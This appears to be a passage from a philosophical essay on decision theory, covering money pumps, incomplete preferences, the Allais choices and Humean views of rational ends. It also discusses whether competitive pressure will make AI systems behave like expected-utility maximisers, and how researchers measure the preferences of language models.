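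The charge of inconsistency seems avoidable, since an agent can satisfy the axioms without aiming to maximise anything. But a theorist who gives this reply still has to answer the more serious charge of vacuity.

Piper doesn't object to using utility theory for investments, lottery tickets or insurance, and she doesn't list the ends that a restricted theory should exclude. But she suggests that readers will sympathise with some restriction if they think a utility maximiser should not be allowed to buy body parts from the poor for 50 cents and sell them to the rich for $50,000. A defender of the permission claim can agree that this trade is monstrous but deny that it is irrational, so the example doesn't add much to her argument. She develops her own alternative, a Kantian theory that bases rationality on logical consistency, in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II* (2013).

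### Dreier's preferences that nobody can act on

The philosopher James Dreier defended the Humean in 1996. He accepted splitting outcomes but argued that transitivity still constrains the resulting preferences. After the split, Maurice prefers being home with no mountains on offer to being in Rome, and he prefers Rome to the mountains. By transitivity, he must also prefer being home with no mountains on offer to being in the mountains.

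Maurice can never make that choice, because if he could choose the mountains, they would be on offer. Dreier calls such preferences non-practical. Maurice can still imagine staying home without cowardice and ask himself whether he would prefer that to climbing. If he would, his preferences are transitive. If he would still rather climb, or if he never noticed the circle and doesn't care about what he refused, he is irrational. We can reach either verdict without deciding whether cowardice is worth avoiding.

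Mamou objects that the test can give the wrong answer. His example is Mauricette, who makes the same choices as Maurice for different reasons. She loves skiing, so she prefers the mountains to home, and she loves Rome even more. But going to Rome makes her homesick if she could have stayed at home, so she prefers home to Rome. Mauricette would not prefer home to the mountains under any description, so she fails the test that Maurice passes, although her preferences seem just as reasonable. It looks as if Dreier could fix this by splitting Rome into two outcomes, Rome with home on offer and Rome without it, and asking her about those instead. But as Mamou says, a test that covered every comparison of this kind would demand a great deal of the agent.

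Herb is a harder case. He can sincerely say that he would prefer Fiat-with-Renault-as-the-alternative to Volkswagen, and give the other answers that transitivity requires. Filipović complains that Dreier's theory must then call Herb rational, and that a few imaginary preferences don't make his real ones any less circular. Dreier would reply that whether an action is rational depends on the preferences behind it, including ones the agent can't act on.

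Dreier shows that a Humean can call somebody irrational without judging that person's goals, but only on evidence from what the person thinks or says about imaginary cases. Broome had already allowed for this, because he concluded only that even a moderate Humean must accept any pattern of practical preferences. Dreier's defence doesn't help an observer who has only a machine's choices to go on.

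### Letting the agent's concerns set the limit

Mamou replies to Broome that decision theory begins after somebody has described the problem, and that the description must include everything the agent cares about. Savage similarly required that a description of the world "leave no relevant aspect undescribed". A textbook problem that offers money for drawing a red ball from an urn assumes that the agent doesn't also enjoy looking at red balls.

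On this view, Maurice can't switch between descriptions to suit himself. He is irrational if the three original outcomes include everything he cares about, but not if it takes the four-outcome description to do that. Decision theory can't determine which is true, so Mamou proposes a separate theory of representation to do so. He argues that Broome's question about descriptions doesn't refute moderate Humeanism, because it is a claim about preferences within a given description.

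Whether preferences are consistent can depend on how the outcomes are described, as a well-known experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman illustrates. They told people about a disease expected to kill 600. Most people preferred saving 200 for certain to a one-third chance of saving all 600. But when the same programmes were described in terms of deaths, most preferred a one-third chance that nobody would die to 400 certain deaths. These preferences are inconsistent if people care only about how many live and die. Someone who cared about the difference between being saved and not dying could consistently have both preferences, however strange that concern might be.

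Filipović thinks this standard is too permissive because it uses the agent's interests twice, first to decide what counts as a separate outcome and then to rank the outcomes. An agent who ranks the same thing differently on two occasions usually has a reason, and that reason can always be used to split the thing into two outcomes.

Herb may be less of a problem here than Filipović suggests. If a high return is his only aim, he has no grounds for splitting "Fiat" into different outcomes depending on the alternative, since a Fiat share pays the same either way. We can then say that his circular preferences conflict with his own goal without evaluating that goal. If he also cares about the alternatives for their own sake, Mamou's view has to accept his preferences. This is probably the best defence of the permission claim against Broome. It preserves a real difference between people who serve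 their goals consistently and people who don't, but it means we can't tell them apart from their choices alone. Mamou's theory of representation also still has to be written, and if it ever ruled out a concern that an agent sincerely had, Broome's objection would return.

### Fixing the model of the world

Engineers usually avoid the problem by deciding in advance what the possible states of the world are. Suppose a model contains only three cities and an amount of money, and that the agent judges each trip by the city where it ends and the money it costs. Let f, j and b be the values in dollars of being in San Francisco, San Jose and Berkeley. The agent that pays $50 for each leg of Ngo's journey must have:

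- j − 50 > f
- b − 50 > j
- f − 50 > b

Adding these inequalities gives f + j + b − 150 > f + j + b, which is impossible. No values for the cities can justify the journey, so the agent's behaviour is inconsistent within this model.

The result depends on which details the modeller left out. Ngo points out that the traveller never returns to exactly the same state: it may be sunburnt, it has new memories, and the sun has moved. People ignore such details because they don't care about them, but the axioms allow an agent to care enormously about the exact timing of rustling leaves. The calculation also assumes that the agent would rather keep its money. And a fixed model doesn't rule out the robot that does nothing, because it might value being at rest.

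Some goals can't be expressed as preferences over momentary states of the world. Ngo's example is an author who wants at least one person to read her book every year for the next thousand years. There may be no surviving record of whether anyone read it the year before, so a snapshot of the world may not show whether she has succeeded. A modeller could add a running tally to the state, but the state would then include part of the history, and the modeller would have to decide how much to include.

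Defenders of the argument from coherence to goals often reply that developers train AI systems by scoring their results. A system that wasted resources by travelling in circles would score badly, so training would tend to remove the habit. This is a good reason to expect trained systems to avoid obvious waste, but it depends on what the developers choose to score. If they gave points for each city visited, training would encourage the circular journey.

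A fixed model therefore lets engineers test a particular machine's consistency for a particular purpose. It gives less support to the permission claim, which is about rational agents in general, because the axioms don't specify the model. Filipović suggests accepting this limitation. He would stop splitting outcomes to preserve transitivity and require it only in some domains. It could then apply to an investor comparing returns on shares but not to Maurice when he chooses between Rome and the mountains.

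## Must a rational or capable agent obey the axioms?

Even when everyone agrees on how to describe the outcomes, somebody still has to explain what is wrong with breaking an axiom. The usual explanation is that the agent would pay for something it could have had for free. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, imagines an academic in 1955 who is choosing between three contracts:

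- A: a full professorship at $5,000
- B: an associate professorship at $5,500
- C: an assistant professorship at $6,000

She prefers A to B and B to C, because each time she would accept slightly less pay for the better title. But she prefers C to A, because C pays so much more. The dean has already offered her A. She pays him $20 to swap it for C, another $20 to swap C for B, and another $20 to swap B for A. She now has the contract she started with and is $60 poorer, and the dean can offer her the same trades again.

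The trick fails if she knows in advance that she will be offered all three swaps and that only the last one costs money. She can see that once she held B she would pay $20 to get A back, so accepting the second swap would leave her with A minus $20. She prefers C to that, so she makes the first swap, refuses the second and keeps C, having lost nothing.

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, answer with a pump that works on people who plan ahead. In a version of it, the academic holds A and the dean makes up to three offers, stopping as soon as she accepts one:

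1. Pay $20 and keep A.
2. Swap A for B.
3. Swap A for C.

If she refuses all three, she keeps A for free. But she knows she would accept the third offer, because she prefers C to A. Refusing the second offer would therefore get her C, and she prefers B to C, so she would accept the second. Refusing the first offer would then get her B. As long as she prefers A to B by more than $20, she accepts the first offer and pays the dean for a contract she already has. With a longer series of offers, Gustafsson can raise the amount she pays above $1,000,000.

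Gustafsson agrees that paying the $20 was rational, since it was her best move given what she would do later. He blames the preferences that made it her best move. He also assumes that rationality can't depend on luck, so if her preferences would force her to pay in some possible situation, they are irrational even if she never meets such a dean.

She could also try to escape by redescribing the outcomes, claiming that "A, having paid for what I could have kept" is different from "A minus $20", and worse. Gustafsson replies that it is irrational to care about this difference for its own sake. He admits that restricting what people may care about is "a departure from a purely formal approach to decision theory". Broome said a moderate Humean could not make this kind of judgement. Gustafsson's restriction is small and wouldn't rule out counting sand, but anyone who uses money pumps to defend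 the permission claim has to accept that at least some concerns are irrational.

### An agent that cannot compare

Completeness is harder to defend than the ban on cycles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates a preferential gap with someone who prefers neither a military career nor the priesthood, but doesn't find them equally good either. A slightly higher army salary would not settle the choice.

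Suppose this person has an offer of an army post at $52,000. He swaps it for a parish at $30,000, since he doesn't prefer the army post to the parish. He then swaps the parish for the same army post at $51,000, since he doesn't prefer the parish to that either. Neither swap went against his preferences, but he has lost $1,000 a year. Someone who was indifferent between the parish and the army post at $52,000 would have refused the second swap, because he would prefer the parish to the army post at $51,000.

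However, nothing forced him to make the second swap. If he had kept the parish, the would-be exploiter would have gained nothing. Gustafsson therefore doesn't rely on this pump, but he does use it to argue that the first swap was a mistake. Making both swaps is irrational, and the mistake can't be the second one, because by then A-plus is gone. Gustafsson also holds that whether a choice is rational can't depend on what the agent does later, so the first swap was a mistake even if the man would have kept the parish. Giving up A-plus left the man with a later choice that might get him a worse version of it and could not get him anything he preferred.

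Gustafsson then builds a pump that exploits this caution. The man holds the army post at $52,000 and gets up to four offers, which stop when he accepts one:

1. The army post at $51,000.
2. The army post at $50,000.
3. The parish at $30,000.
4. The parish at $29,000.

If he refuses all four offers, he keeps the post at $52,000. At the fourth offer, he might choose either the parish at $29,000 or his original post, since he prefers neither to the other. Refusing the third offer therefore risks leaving him with the parish at $29,000, with no chance of anything he prefers to the parish at $30,000, so he would accept the third. At the second offer, then, he is choosing between the army at $50,000 and the parish at $30,000, and he might choose either. Refusing the first offer therefore risks the army at $50,000, with no chance of anything he prefers to the army at $51,000. So he accepts the first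 offer and gives up $1,000 a year without getting anything in return.

Completeness does not require anyone to have ranked every pair of options in advance. Gustafsson compares this to a calculator, which can work out any sum without having all the answers stored. But the man would still have no ranking after comparing the two careers.

### Never choosing worse than what one has refused

The philosopher Elliott Thornley thinks an agent with preferential gaps can avoid this kind of loss by never choosing an option that is worse than one it has already turned down. After swapping the army post at $52,000 for the parish, the man would refuse the army post at $51,000.

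The rule also defeats the pump with four offers. If the man has refused the parish at $30,000, he can't later accept it at $29,000, so at the end he keeps his original post. If he has refused the army at $51,000, he can't accept it at $50,000. Refusing the first offer can therefore lead only to the parish at $30,000 or the army at $52,000. He considers neither outcome worse than the army at $51,000, and he prefers one of them to it, so the same caution that made him exploitable before now leads him to refuse the first offer.

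Importantly, the rule never makes him act against his preferences. To do that, it would have to forbid some option Y because Y is worse than an option X that he turned down, and leave him only with options he likes less than Y. By transitivity, every option he had left would be worse than X, and someone who plans ahead would not have turned down X to get there. The argument assumes that he knows what offers are coming and that his strict preferences are transitive.

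Sami Petersen proves a more general result in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023). John Wentworth and David Lorell had argued that preferential gaps lead agents to choose plans worse than others they could have followed. Petersen's agent considers the plans acceptable to it now and picks one that was not worse than any of the others at an earlier point. Petersen shows that this agent can't be forced into a sure loss and won't drift into one, even when chance events affect the results. The proof doesn't require full transitivity, only that no cycle of "at least as good as" comparisons includes a strict preference.

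This escape requires the agent to remember what it has turned down and to plan ahead. Its past choices also start to act like preferences. Once the man has given up the army post at $52,000 for the parish, he will refuse the same post at $51,000 every time, just as if he preferred the parish. After enough choices, he might behave like someone who ranks everything. Petersen calls this worry "trammelling" and proves limits on it. No gaps close unless new options appear, and even then the number of options the agent can't compare limits how far the gaps can close, however many choices it faces.

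Petersen also argues that we should separate what an agent may choose from what it does choose. A mule that can't compare hay with water may set off towards either. Once it is walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it was free to go to the water at the start. Critics reply that an agent which picks a plan and keeps to it has, in effect, completed its preferences at the first step. They are right that it may look the same as an agent with complete preferences to someone watching a single run. But the difference matters to anyone predicting the choice beforehand, because a complete ranking with a strict preference would allow only one choice.

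Gustafsson would object that Thornley's rule violates what he calls decision-tree separability, the principle that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach. If two men with the same preferences must both choose between the parish and the army at $51,000, and only one of them has turned down the army at $52,000, Thornley's rule requires that man to take the parish but lets the other choose either. Gustafsson regards the lost $52,000 post as a sunk cost that should not affect anyone's decision. He grants that his money pump would fail if it were irrational for people to depart from their plans without preferring to, but he can't see why it would be.

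Thornley's argument is about what capable machines will do, so he doesn't need to show that the rule is rationally required, only that a machine can follow it without acting against its preferences. Gustafsson's position also has the awkward implication that a man who is certain he will keep the parish would still be irrational to give up A-plus for it, because of a second swap he knows he won't make. The case for completeness is therefore considerably weaker than the case against cycles. Someone with cyclic preferences can escape the dean only by acting against a preference or changing it, whereas someone with a gap in his preferences only has to settle a choice they left open.

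If completeness fails, some of the other axioms lose support too. Gustafsson's argument for full transitivity, for example, uses completeness to rule out an agent that likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, but can't compare A with C.

### The Allais choices

Independence faces a different challenge, which the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. Consider two pairs of lotteries:

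| | $5 million | $1 million | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 10% | 0% | 90% |
| L2 | 0% | 11% | 89% |
| L3 | 10% | 89% | 1% |
| L4 | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Most people prefer L1 to L2 and L4 to L3. No utility function allows both preferences. If we set the utility of nothing at 0, preferring L1 to L2 means that 0.1 × u($5m) > 0.11 × u($1m). Preferring L4 to L3 means that u($1m) > 0.89 × u($1m) + 0.1 × u($5m). Subtracting 0.89 × u($1m) from both sides gives 0.11 × u($1m) > 0.1 × u($5m), which contradicts the first inequality.

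The philosopher Lara Buchak thinks these preferences can be rational. Her theory adds a risk function, r, which represents how much an agent cares about benefits it might not get. To value a lottery, we start with the utility of its worst outcome. For each better outcome, in order, we then add the increase in utility over the previous one, multiplied by r(p), where p is the probability of doing at least that well. If r(p) = p for every p, the result is expected utility.

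Suppose the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million are 0, 1 and 2, and that r(p) = p². The values are then:

- L1: 0.1² × 2 = 0.02
- L2: 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121
- L3: 0.99² × 1 + 0.1² × 1 = 0.9901
- L4: 1² × 1 = 1

This agent prefers L1 to L2 and L4 to L3, as most people do. An expected utility maximiser with the same utilities would choose L3 over L4, because 0.89 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.09.

Two coffee drinkers illustrate why someone might want the extra function. Both prefer one cup for certain to a coin toss between two cups and none. One can't tolerate a second cup, while the other would enjoy both cups equally but cares a lot about being sure of getting some coffee. Expected utility theory has to treat both drinkers as getting less value from the second cup, which is false of the second drinker. Buchak can give the second drinker equal utilities for each cup and a cautious risk function.

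Defenders of independence often reply that the Allais outcomes are badly described. Ending up with nothing after refusing a certain million may bring regret, and "nothing, with regret" can have a lower utility than "nothing". This saves the axiom by splitting outcomes, which raises the difficulties that Maurice and Herb illustrated. Others object that people who violate independence may make plans they later abandon, or may refuse free information. Gustafsson thinks a money pump works against them too. As with preferential gaps, the strength of these objections depends largely on whether an agent may stick to a plan because of how the whole plan turns out.

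Buchak's theory would change what counts as consistent but would not add any limit on final goals, so it leaves the permission claim standing. A sand-counter could be cautious or reckless about its chances of a high count and still be rational in her sense.

### Will capable machines stop being exploitable?

The AI researchers Steve Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky predict that capable AI systems will act as if they maximised expected utility. The argument is that being exploited makes a system less competent, and that developers will work hard to make their systems competent. Bales thinks this argument fails, whether or not its conclusion would help anyone predict what the systems will do.

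The first problem is that nobody has found a money pump for continuity. A machine might pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of some terrible outcome, and the same penny to avoid a 1% risk, a 0.1% risk or any smaller one. This violates continuity, but the machine has no guaranteed loss because each penny buys it a little safety. Bales suggests that a machine built to promote wellbeing might behave like this if it treated the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad. He is more sympathetic than Thornley to the money pump for completeness, and suspects that it works when the aim is to model how machines behave.

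Bales also doubts that competition removes every exploitable pattern. Company boards are under heavy commercial pressure, but many decide by majority vote, which can produce cycles. Suppose three directors rank three plans as follows:

- Alice: Z, X, Y
- Bob: X, Y, Z
- Carol: Y, Z, X

On a board of three directors, two prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. The board's preferences are therefore cyclic, although each director's are transitive. Companies keep voting this way, presumably because nobody exploits the cycle to take their money or because voting has other advantages.

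Immunity to money pumps may not benefit a machine much either. To pump a machine, someone has to know about its cyclic preferences, want to exploit them and own the things to be traded. A person with all these advantages could probably find an easier way to take its money. Fraudsters use false information and successful investors know more than the people they trade with, and both methods work on agents that obey every axiom. Developers might therefore do better to teach a system about finance than to remove its last inconsistency.

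A machine might even have a reason not to make its successor consistent. If it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a successor with transitive preferences must lack at least one of these preferences. The successor might prefer A to C, for example, and spend money to get A instead of C. The original machine prefers C to A, so it would regard that as paying for the worse option.

Bales concludes that competition will still probably push AI systems towards expected utility maximisation, most strongly in situations that they often face and where others might exploit them. This prediction is weaker than Omohundro and Yudkowsky's, and it seems to fit the example of the boards. A company would soon change its voting procedure if cyclical votes lost it money every week, but it could keep the same procedure for decades if nobody ever triggered the cycle.

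### The cost of computing the best choice

Obeying the axioms in every choice may also require more computation than any computer could perform. Bales cites arguments by the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and colleagues, and by Peter Bossaerts and colleagues, that maximising expected utility is computationally intractable when an agent describes the world in enough detail. They apply this even to agents that never calculate a utility, because an agent that always chose as if it had would somehow have solved the same problem.

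In *Computationally Tractable Choice*, the economist Modibo Camara shows that if an agent's choices satisfy the expected utility axioms and are feasible to compute, they look like a form of choice bracketing. This means dividing a large decision into smaller ones and settling each separately. For example, a shopper could choose bread without thinking about soap, but would have trouble if the value of every item depended on every other item in the basket. Camara also shows that an agent with limited computing power can sometimes do better by using rules of thumb that violate the axioms, so a capable machine might have a good reason to make choices that look irrational.

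Results like these depend on unproved assumptions about which problems are hard. The most common is that P does not equal NP, which roughly means that some problems are much harder to solve than their solutions are to check. That question is still open, so results that need only this assumption keep their support. The Exponential Time Hypothesis is a stronger claim about how long one logic problem must take to solve. OpenAI's AI refuted it in October 2026 with a machine-checked proof, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported that month in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. Intractability arguments that assumed the hypothesis have lost that support, though their conclusions could still be true.

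When maximizing expected utility perfectly is intractable, a machine can use a coarser description of the world or approximate the best choice. Bales thinks expected utility theory could still be a good model of such a machine.

### Measuring the preferences of language models

Researchers can now look for coherent preferences in AI systems. In *Utility Engineering*, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues (2025) asked language models which of two outcomes they preferred, drawing the pairs from a set of 500 short descriptions. The researchers asked each question repeatedly, with the outcomes in both orders, then fitted a utility to each outcome, allowing for randomness in the answers.

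The fitted utilities predicted the answers better for more capable models, as measured by a general knowledge test. Cycles also became rarer, falling below 1% of the sampled triples of outcomes in the largest models. Larger models valued lotteries closer to the average utility of their prizes. Nobody had trained the models to satisfy the axioms, so this is some evidence for the kind of pressure that Bales describes. A simpler possible explanation is that larger models are better at reproducing the fairly consistent opinions in human writing.

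The method has trouble detecting violations of completeness, because the models had to pick one outcome from each pair even if they couldn't compare the two. A model that can't compare two outcomes and picks each half the time gets the same result as a model that is indifferent. So does a model that always picks whichever outcome comes first, since the researchers average over the two orders. For a better test, researchers could add a small benefit to one outcome, like the raise that didn't tempt the would-be priest, and see whether the answers shift decisively towards it, as they would if the model had been indifferent.

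Preferences can also depend on wording. In Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem, people gave conflicting answers depending on whether the question mentioned lives saved or deaths. A language model could likewise have consistent preferences under one wording and different but equally consistent preferences under another. Finding few cycles within a single set of questions can't rule this out.

A model can also act differently from how it answers. Mazeika and colleagues partly addressed this by asking open-ended questions, and found that larger models more often gave the answer with the highest fitted utility. But these answers had no consequences for the model or anyone else, whereas the arguments about exploitation concern an agent that makes trades and keeps the results. A closer test would give a model a budget and a task, let it buy and sell things that affect the task, and then offer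 it the dean's three swaps.

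## Can a goal itself be irrational?

Money pumps and the Allais choices test whether an agent's preferences fit together. The permission claim adds that if they do, nothing the agent wants for its own sake can be irrational. The best-known argument for this comes from Hume, in *Of the Passions*, the second book of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). In steps, it runs:

1. Reason deals only with truth and falsehood, so something can conflict with reason only if it can be true or false.
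2. Only what represents the world, as a belief does, can be true or false.
3. Passions, which for Hume include desires, don't represent anything.
4. Therefore no passion can conflict with reason.

Hume supported the third step by comparing anger to being thirsty, sick or more than five feet tall. Each is a condition a person is in and doesn't represent anything else, so it can't be inaccurate. He concluded that someone could prefer "the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of my finger" without going against reason.

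Desires can still be criticized under this argument. Someone may long for a fruit because he expects it to taste delicious, and Hume says the longing stops once he learns that it doesn't. The belief was unreasonable, not the longing. People can also call a desire cruel or ruinous. Hume traced moral judgements to feeling, so he could condemn someone who would let the world end to avoid a scratched finger, while denying that this person had reasoned badly.

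But the argument also rules out some criticism that defenders of the permission claim want to keep. Hume said that it is also not contrary to reason to prefer what one admits is one's lesser good. If no preference can conflict with reason, circular preferences can't either, and the academic who paid the dean $60 to end up where she started did nothing irrational. Cullity and Gaut (1997) conclude in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a collection on practical reason, that Hume had no notion of a reason that justifies an action, not even a reason to take the means to what one wants. Hubin (1999), in *What's Special About Humeanism*, agrees that "Humean" theories of practical rationality descend from Hume's work but are not his.

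Cullity and Gaut find Hume's scepticism unconvincing. The first step of his argument relies on the assumption that reason's only task is to find truths, which is what his opponents deny. They also consider a man who wants to save a tooth and knows that only a dentist can save it, but has no inclination to see one. He seems irrational, but Hume's view can't count him as irrational because he has no false belief.

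Many present-day Humeans therefore hold a milder view, which Fehige (2001) defines in *Instrumentalism* as the doctrine that our choice of means can be more or less rational but our ends can't. This is close to the permission claim, but Hume's argument can't support it. His argument exempts all desires from rational criticism, including those of the man with the bad tooth, so Humeans need a different argument for exempting only final goals.

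### Pain on a future Tuesday

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit gives the counterexample of a man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain on Wednesday, even though he knows that the agony will hurt as much as it would on any other day and that he will be the one who feels it.

His preferences on Monday could satisfy every axiom. Suppose his utility is minus the number of hours of pain he will have on days other than Tuesday. Ten hours of agony on Tuesday score 0 and one hour of mild pain on Wednesday scores −1, so he picks the agony. The argument against the permission claim is then short:

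1. The man's preferences can be consistent, and they depend on no false belief.
2. They are irrational all the same, because the name of the day is no reason to care less about a pain.
3. Therefore consistent preferences can be irrational.

Parfit's man does, however, mind the pain as much as anyone once Tuesday arrives. On Monday he would pay $20 to move an operation from Wednesday to Tuesday, and just after midnight he would pay another $20 to move it back. A Humean could object that his preferences on the two days conflict, without criticising any goal. The axioms cover only preferences at a single time, so this objection would need a further requirement, but that would still be a requirement of consistency.

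The philosopher Sharon Street therefore also considers a man, Indy, who is still indifferent to his pain when Tuesday comes. She argues that he doesn't seem so irrational if we imagine him in detail. Perhaps because of some odd evolutionary history, Indy becomes detached from pain every Tuesday, like a monk walking calmly over hot coals. He feels the pain but doesn't suffer from it in the ordinary way, so it makes sense for him to schedule operations on Tuesdays.

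Richard Chappell (2009), in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*, replies that Street has changed the example. If Indy were locked in a dungeon without a calendar, he could tell that it was Tuesday by noticing that he had stopped minding pain. His preferences may therefore depend on how pain feels to him, not on the day. To separate the two, Chappell imagines a machine that can produce any experience and block Indy's detachment. Indy must choose between intense suffering on Tuesday and moderate suffering on Wednesday. If he picks Wednesday, he was never indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays, and if he picks Tuesday, he no longer looks reasonable.

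This repairs the example, but the second premise still depends on our finding the man in the repaired example irrational. Street holds more generally that what people have reason to do depends on what they value. She could say that such a man would be very unlike us but would not be making a mistake.

Fehige's account of ends gives Humeans another reply. He proposes, roughly, that something is dear to a person if imagining it fully and vividly would please them more than imagining its opposite. A plumber can love his children while thinking only about a dripping tap, because imagining them happy would please him. By this test, the Tuesday man may care about Tuesday's agony after all. If imagining it fully and vividly would distress him, he is failing to look after something that already matters to him.

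Korsgaard (1999) distrusts a similar move in *The Myth of Egoism*. She thinks people who say that an addict doesn't "really want" heroin are using the word "really" to hide a view about what it is rational to want. Fehige can answer that his test is a matter of psychological fact. But a man who could fully imagine next Tuesday's agony and stay perfectly cheerful would pass the test, and Parfit would still call him irrational.

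Some philosophers say the man goes wrong by being arbitrary. We distrust a scientific theory that makes an unexplained exception for Tuesdays, and perhaps rational goals must also avoid such exceptions. However, scientists avoid them because they make a theory less likely to be true, and a Humean denies that goals can be true. The requirement might also rule out too many goals. A mother who cares more about her own daughter than about an equally deserving stranger may be unable to justify this exception to the stranger, but few people would call her irrational.

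If Parfit is right, the permission claim is not universally true, but that alone wouldn't show that counting sand is irrational. Parfit's man already cares about pain, and his mistake seems to be ignoring it on one day of the week for no reason. The sand-counter makes no such exception, so a critic would have to argue that grains of sand give nobody a reason to count them.

### Korsgaard on why we should take the means

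Christine Korsgaard attacks the idea that reason could govern means alone. In *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, Korsgaard (2008) observes that most philosophers think it uncontroversial that reason requires us to take the means to our ends, but have not said where this requirement comes from. Together with her lecture on egoism, the paper suggests this argument:

1. Reason requires us to take the means to our ends.
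2. A requirement of reason must be one that people can break.
3. If someone's end is just whatever moves them most, nobody can break this requirement.
4. So having an end must involve having some reason to pursue it, even when another desire is stronger.
5. So there must also be requirements about which ends to have.

A person might decide to have a tooth filled and then stay in bed on the morning of the appointment. If her goal is whatever she most wants at the time, then her goal that morning is to stay in bed, and she achieves it. We can say that she fails only if there is some sense in which she still ought to be trying to get the tooth filled.

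Korsgaard distinguishes failures of this kind from mistakes. A woman who mistakes white vinegar for vodka and adds vermouth and olives has made a factual error, but her action makes sense given what she believes. If every failure to take the means were an error like this, "you ought to see a dentist" would be only a prediction of what the listener would do with better information, not advice.

The step from 4 to 5 is the weakest. The patient's decision could create a standard for her behaviour even if nothing required her to make that decision. Many philosophers distinguish an intention, which settles what someone is going to do, from their strongest desire at the time. Given this distinction, she can break the rule by keeping her intention to have the filling while refusing to do what she knows it requires.

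The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) similarly distinguishes what fits with a person's other attitudes from what the person has reason to do. Its example is a madman whose strongest desire is to start a nuclear war and who knows that pressing a certain button will start one. If he intends the war but refuses to press the button, his attitudes conflict, but it doesn't follow that he ought to press it. Way's *Rationality, instrumental* (2012) likewise notes that we ought not to take wicked or crazy means to an end.

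One way to allow for this is to treat the means–end rule as a ban on intending an end and believing that a means is necessary for it while not intending that means. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality*, the madman could then comply by intending to press the button, giving up the war, or ceasing to believe that he needs the button. Any of these would satisfy the rule, so it needs no reason in favour of war. Critics object to treating the options equally, because talking himself into believing that the button is disconnected seems a poor way for him to become more rational. But on this reading we can still criticise a conflict between means and ends without approving the end, and Korsgaard needs to exclude that possibility.

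Other critics deny Korsgaard's first premise. In *Against All Reason?*, Stephen Finlay argues that the means–end rule must be one that people can reasonably be expected to follow and are able to break, and that no interpretation of it meets both conditions. *Practical Nihilism* objects that Korsgaard's argument shows only that a view is unstable if the means–end rule is its sole requirement on action. We could escape the instability by adding requirements on ends, as she does, or by giving up all requirements on action. She assumes that nobody can live by the second option, but the article argues that it is available.

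### Dreier and the tortoise

James Dreier, who defended the Humean against Broome, offers a reason to accept the means–end rule and no other. Jollimore (2005), in *Why Is Instrumental Rationality Rational*, quotes Dreier's statement of the rule: if you desire some result, and believe that by doing something you will bring it about, then you ought to do that thing.

Dreier borrows a story by Lewis Carroll in which a tortoise accepts the premises of a valid argument but not its conclusion. Achilles gets the tortoise to accept a further premise, "if those premises are true, so is the conclusion", but the tortoise still doesn't draw the conclusion. Achilles can go on adding premises forever. *Constructivism and particularism* explains that knowing a form of inference is valid is different from reasoning with it. Someone who has only the knowledge can keep accepting premises without ever reaching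 the conclusion.

Dreier's version replaces premises with desires. Suppose Ann wants to catch a train and believes she must leave now, but this doesn't move her to leave. We might try giving her a second desire, to do whatever gets her what she wants. Leaving would now satisfy both desires, but her trouble was that she doesn't act on what would satisfy her desires, so the second desire doesn't move her either. The means–end rule therefore can't get its authority from a desire to follow it. Anyone who can act for reasons at all must already be disposed to follow it.

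Other rules differ from the means–end rule. If Ann doesn't care about promises, a desire to keep them would supply the motivation she lacks, provided that she follows the means–end rule. A Humean can therefore say that whether Ann should keep her promises depends on what she wants, while the means–end rule binds her whatever she wants.

Cullity and Gaut also point out that the means–end rule is categorical, meaning that it applies to people whatever their desires. Once a Humean accepts one categorical rule, it seems arbitrary to refuse all others. Dreier gives the best answer to this complaint by explaining why the means–end rule might be special.

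But even if a rule is indispensable, it may not be the only one. Reasoning about beliefs also needs some basic rule of inference, as the tortoise illustrates. A reasoner could follow that rule perfectly and still ignore the evidence, like the hospital planner that trusted tap water to cure pneumonia. Most people would fault such a reasoner, but Dreier's kind of argument gives no grounds for doing so. Jollimore similarly notes that purely formal methods of forming beliefs need material from some other source. The same may be true of goals.

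### Aristotle on deliberating well

Humeans and their critics usually treat finding the means and assessing the end as separate tasks. Aristotle thought that doing the first well depended on the second. Sparks and Wright quote him as saying that the good deliberator aims at the best good that a human being can achieve in action. In premises, the argument they find in him is roughly:

1. To deliberate is to work out which actions would make up one's end, and not merely which would cause it.
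2. To deliberate well is to find actions that make up a good human life.
3. No actions that make up a bad end can do this.
4. Therefore nobody deliberates well in pursuit of a bad end.

On this view, the proper end of an orator who wants to persuade a crowd is good persuasion. If he tells them something false or manipulates them, he achieves something else, so he has not found an efficient way to that end. Deliberating well also takes character. A callous visitor may fail to notice that a bereaved friend needs comfort, and no skill in planning will help with a need he hasn't seen.

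A Humean will say that the second premise includes goodness in the meaning of "deliberate well". Aristotle himself had a separate word, "cleverness", for the ability to achieve any goal one sets oneself. In the *Nicomachean Ethics* he calls this ability praiseworthy if the goal is noble and mere villainy if it is base. He and the Humean could agree that a swindler is clever. They disagree about whether anything besides what people want makes some goals worth pursuing, and Aristotle's answer depends on his account of what is good for human beings. That account might apply to the orator, but it doesn't cover what would be good for a creature of another kind, so it can't be used directly to judge the sand-counter.

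### Doubts about means–end rationality itself

The arguments so far mostly accept that taking the means to one's ends is at least part of being rational. But in *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality*, Kurt Sylvan argues that this means–end rule is not a basic requirement, and that something else explains why sensible plans are rational.

Much of the case comes from examining ordinary plans. Someone building a toy house for fun lays one block after another. Sylvan thinks laying a block is better described as part of building the house than as a means to it. Buying the blocks is a precondition, which puts the builder in a position to start. Few steps are means in the strict sense once we set aside parts and preconditions.

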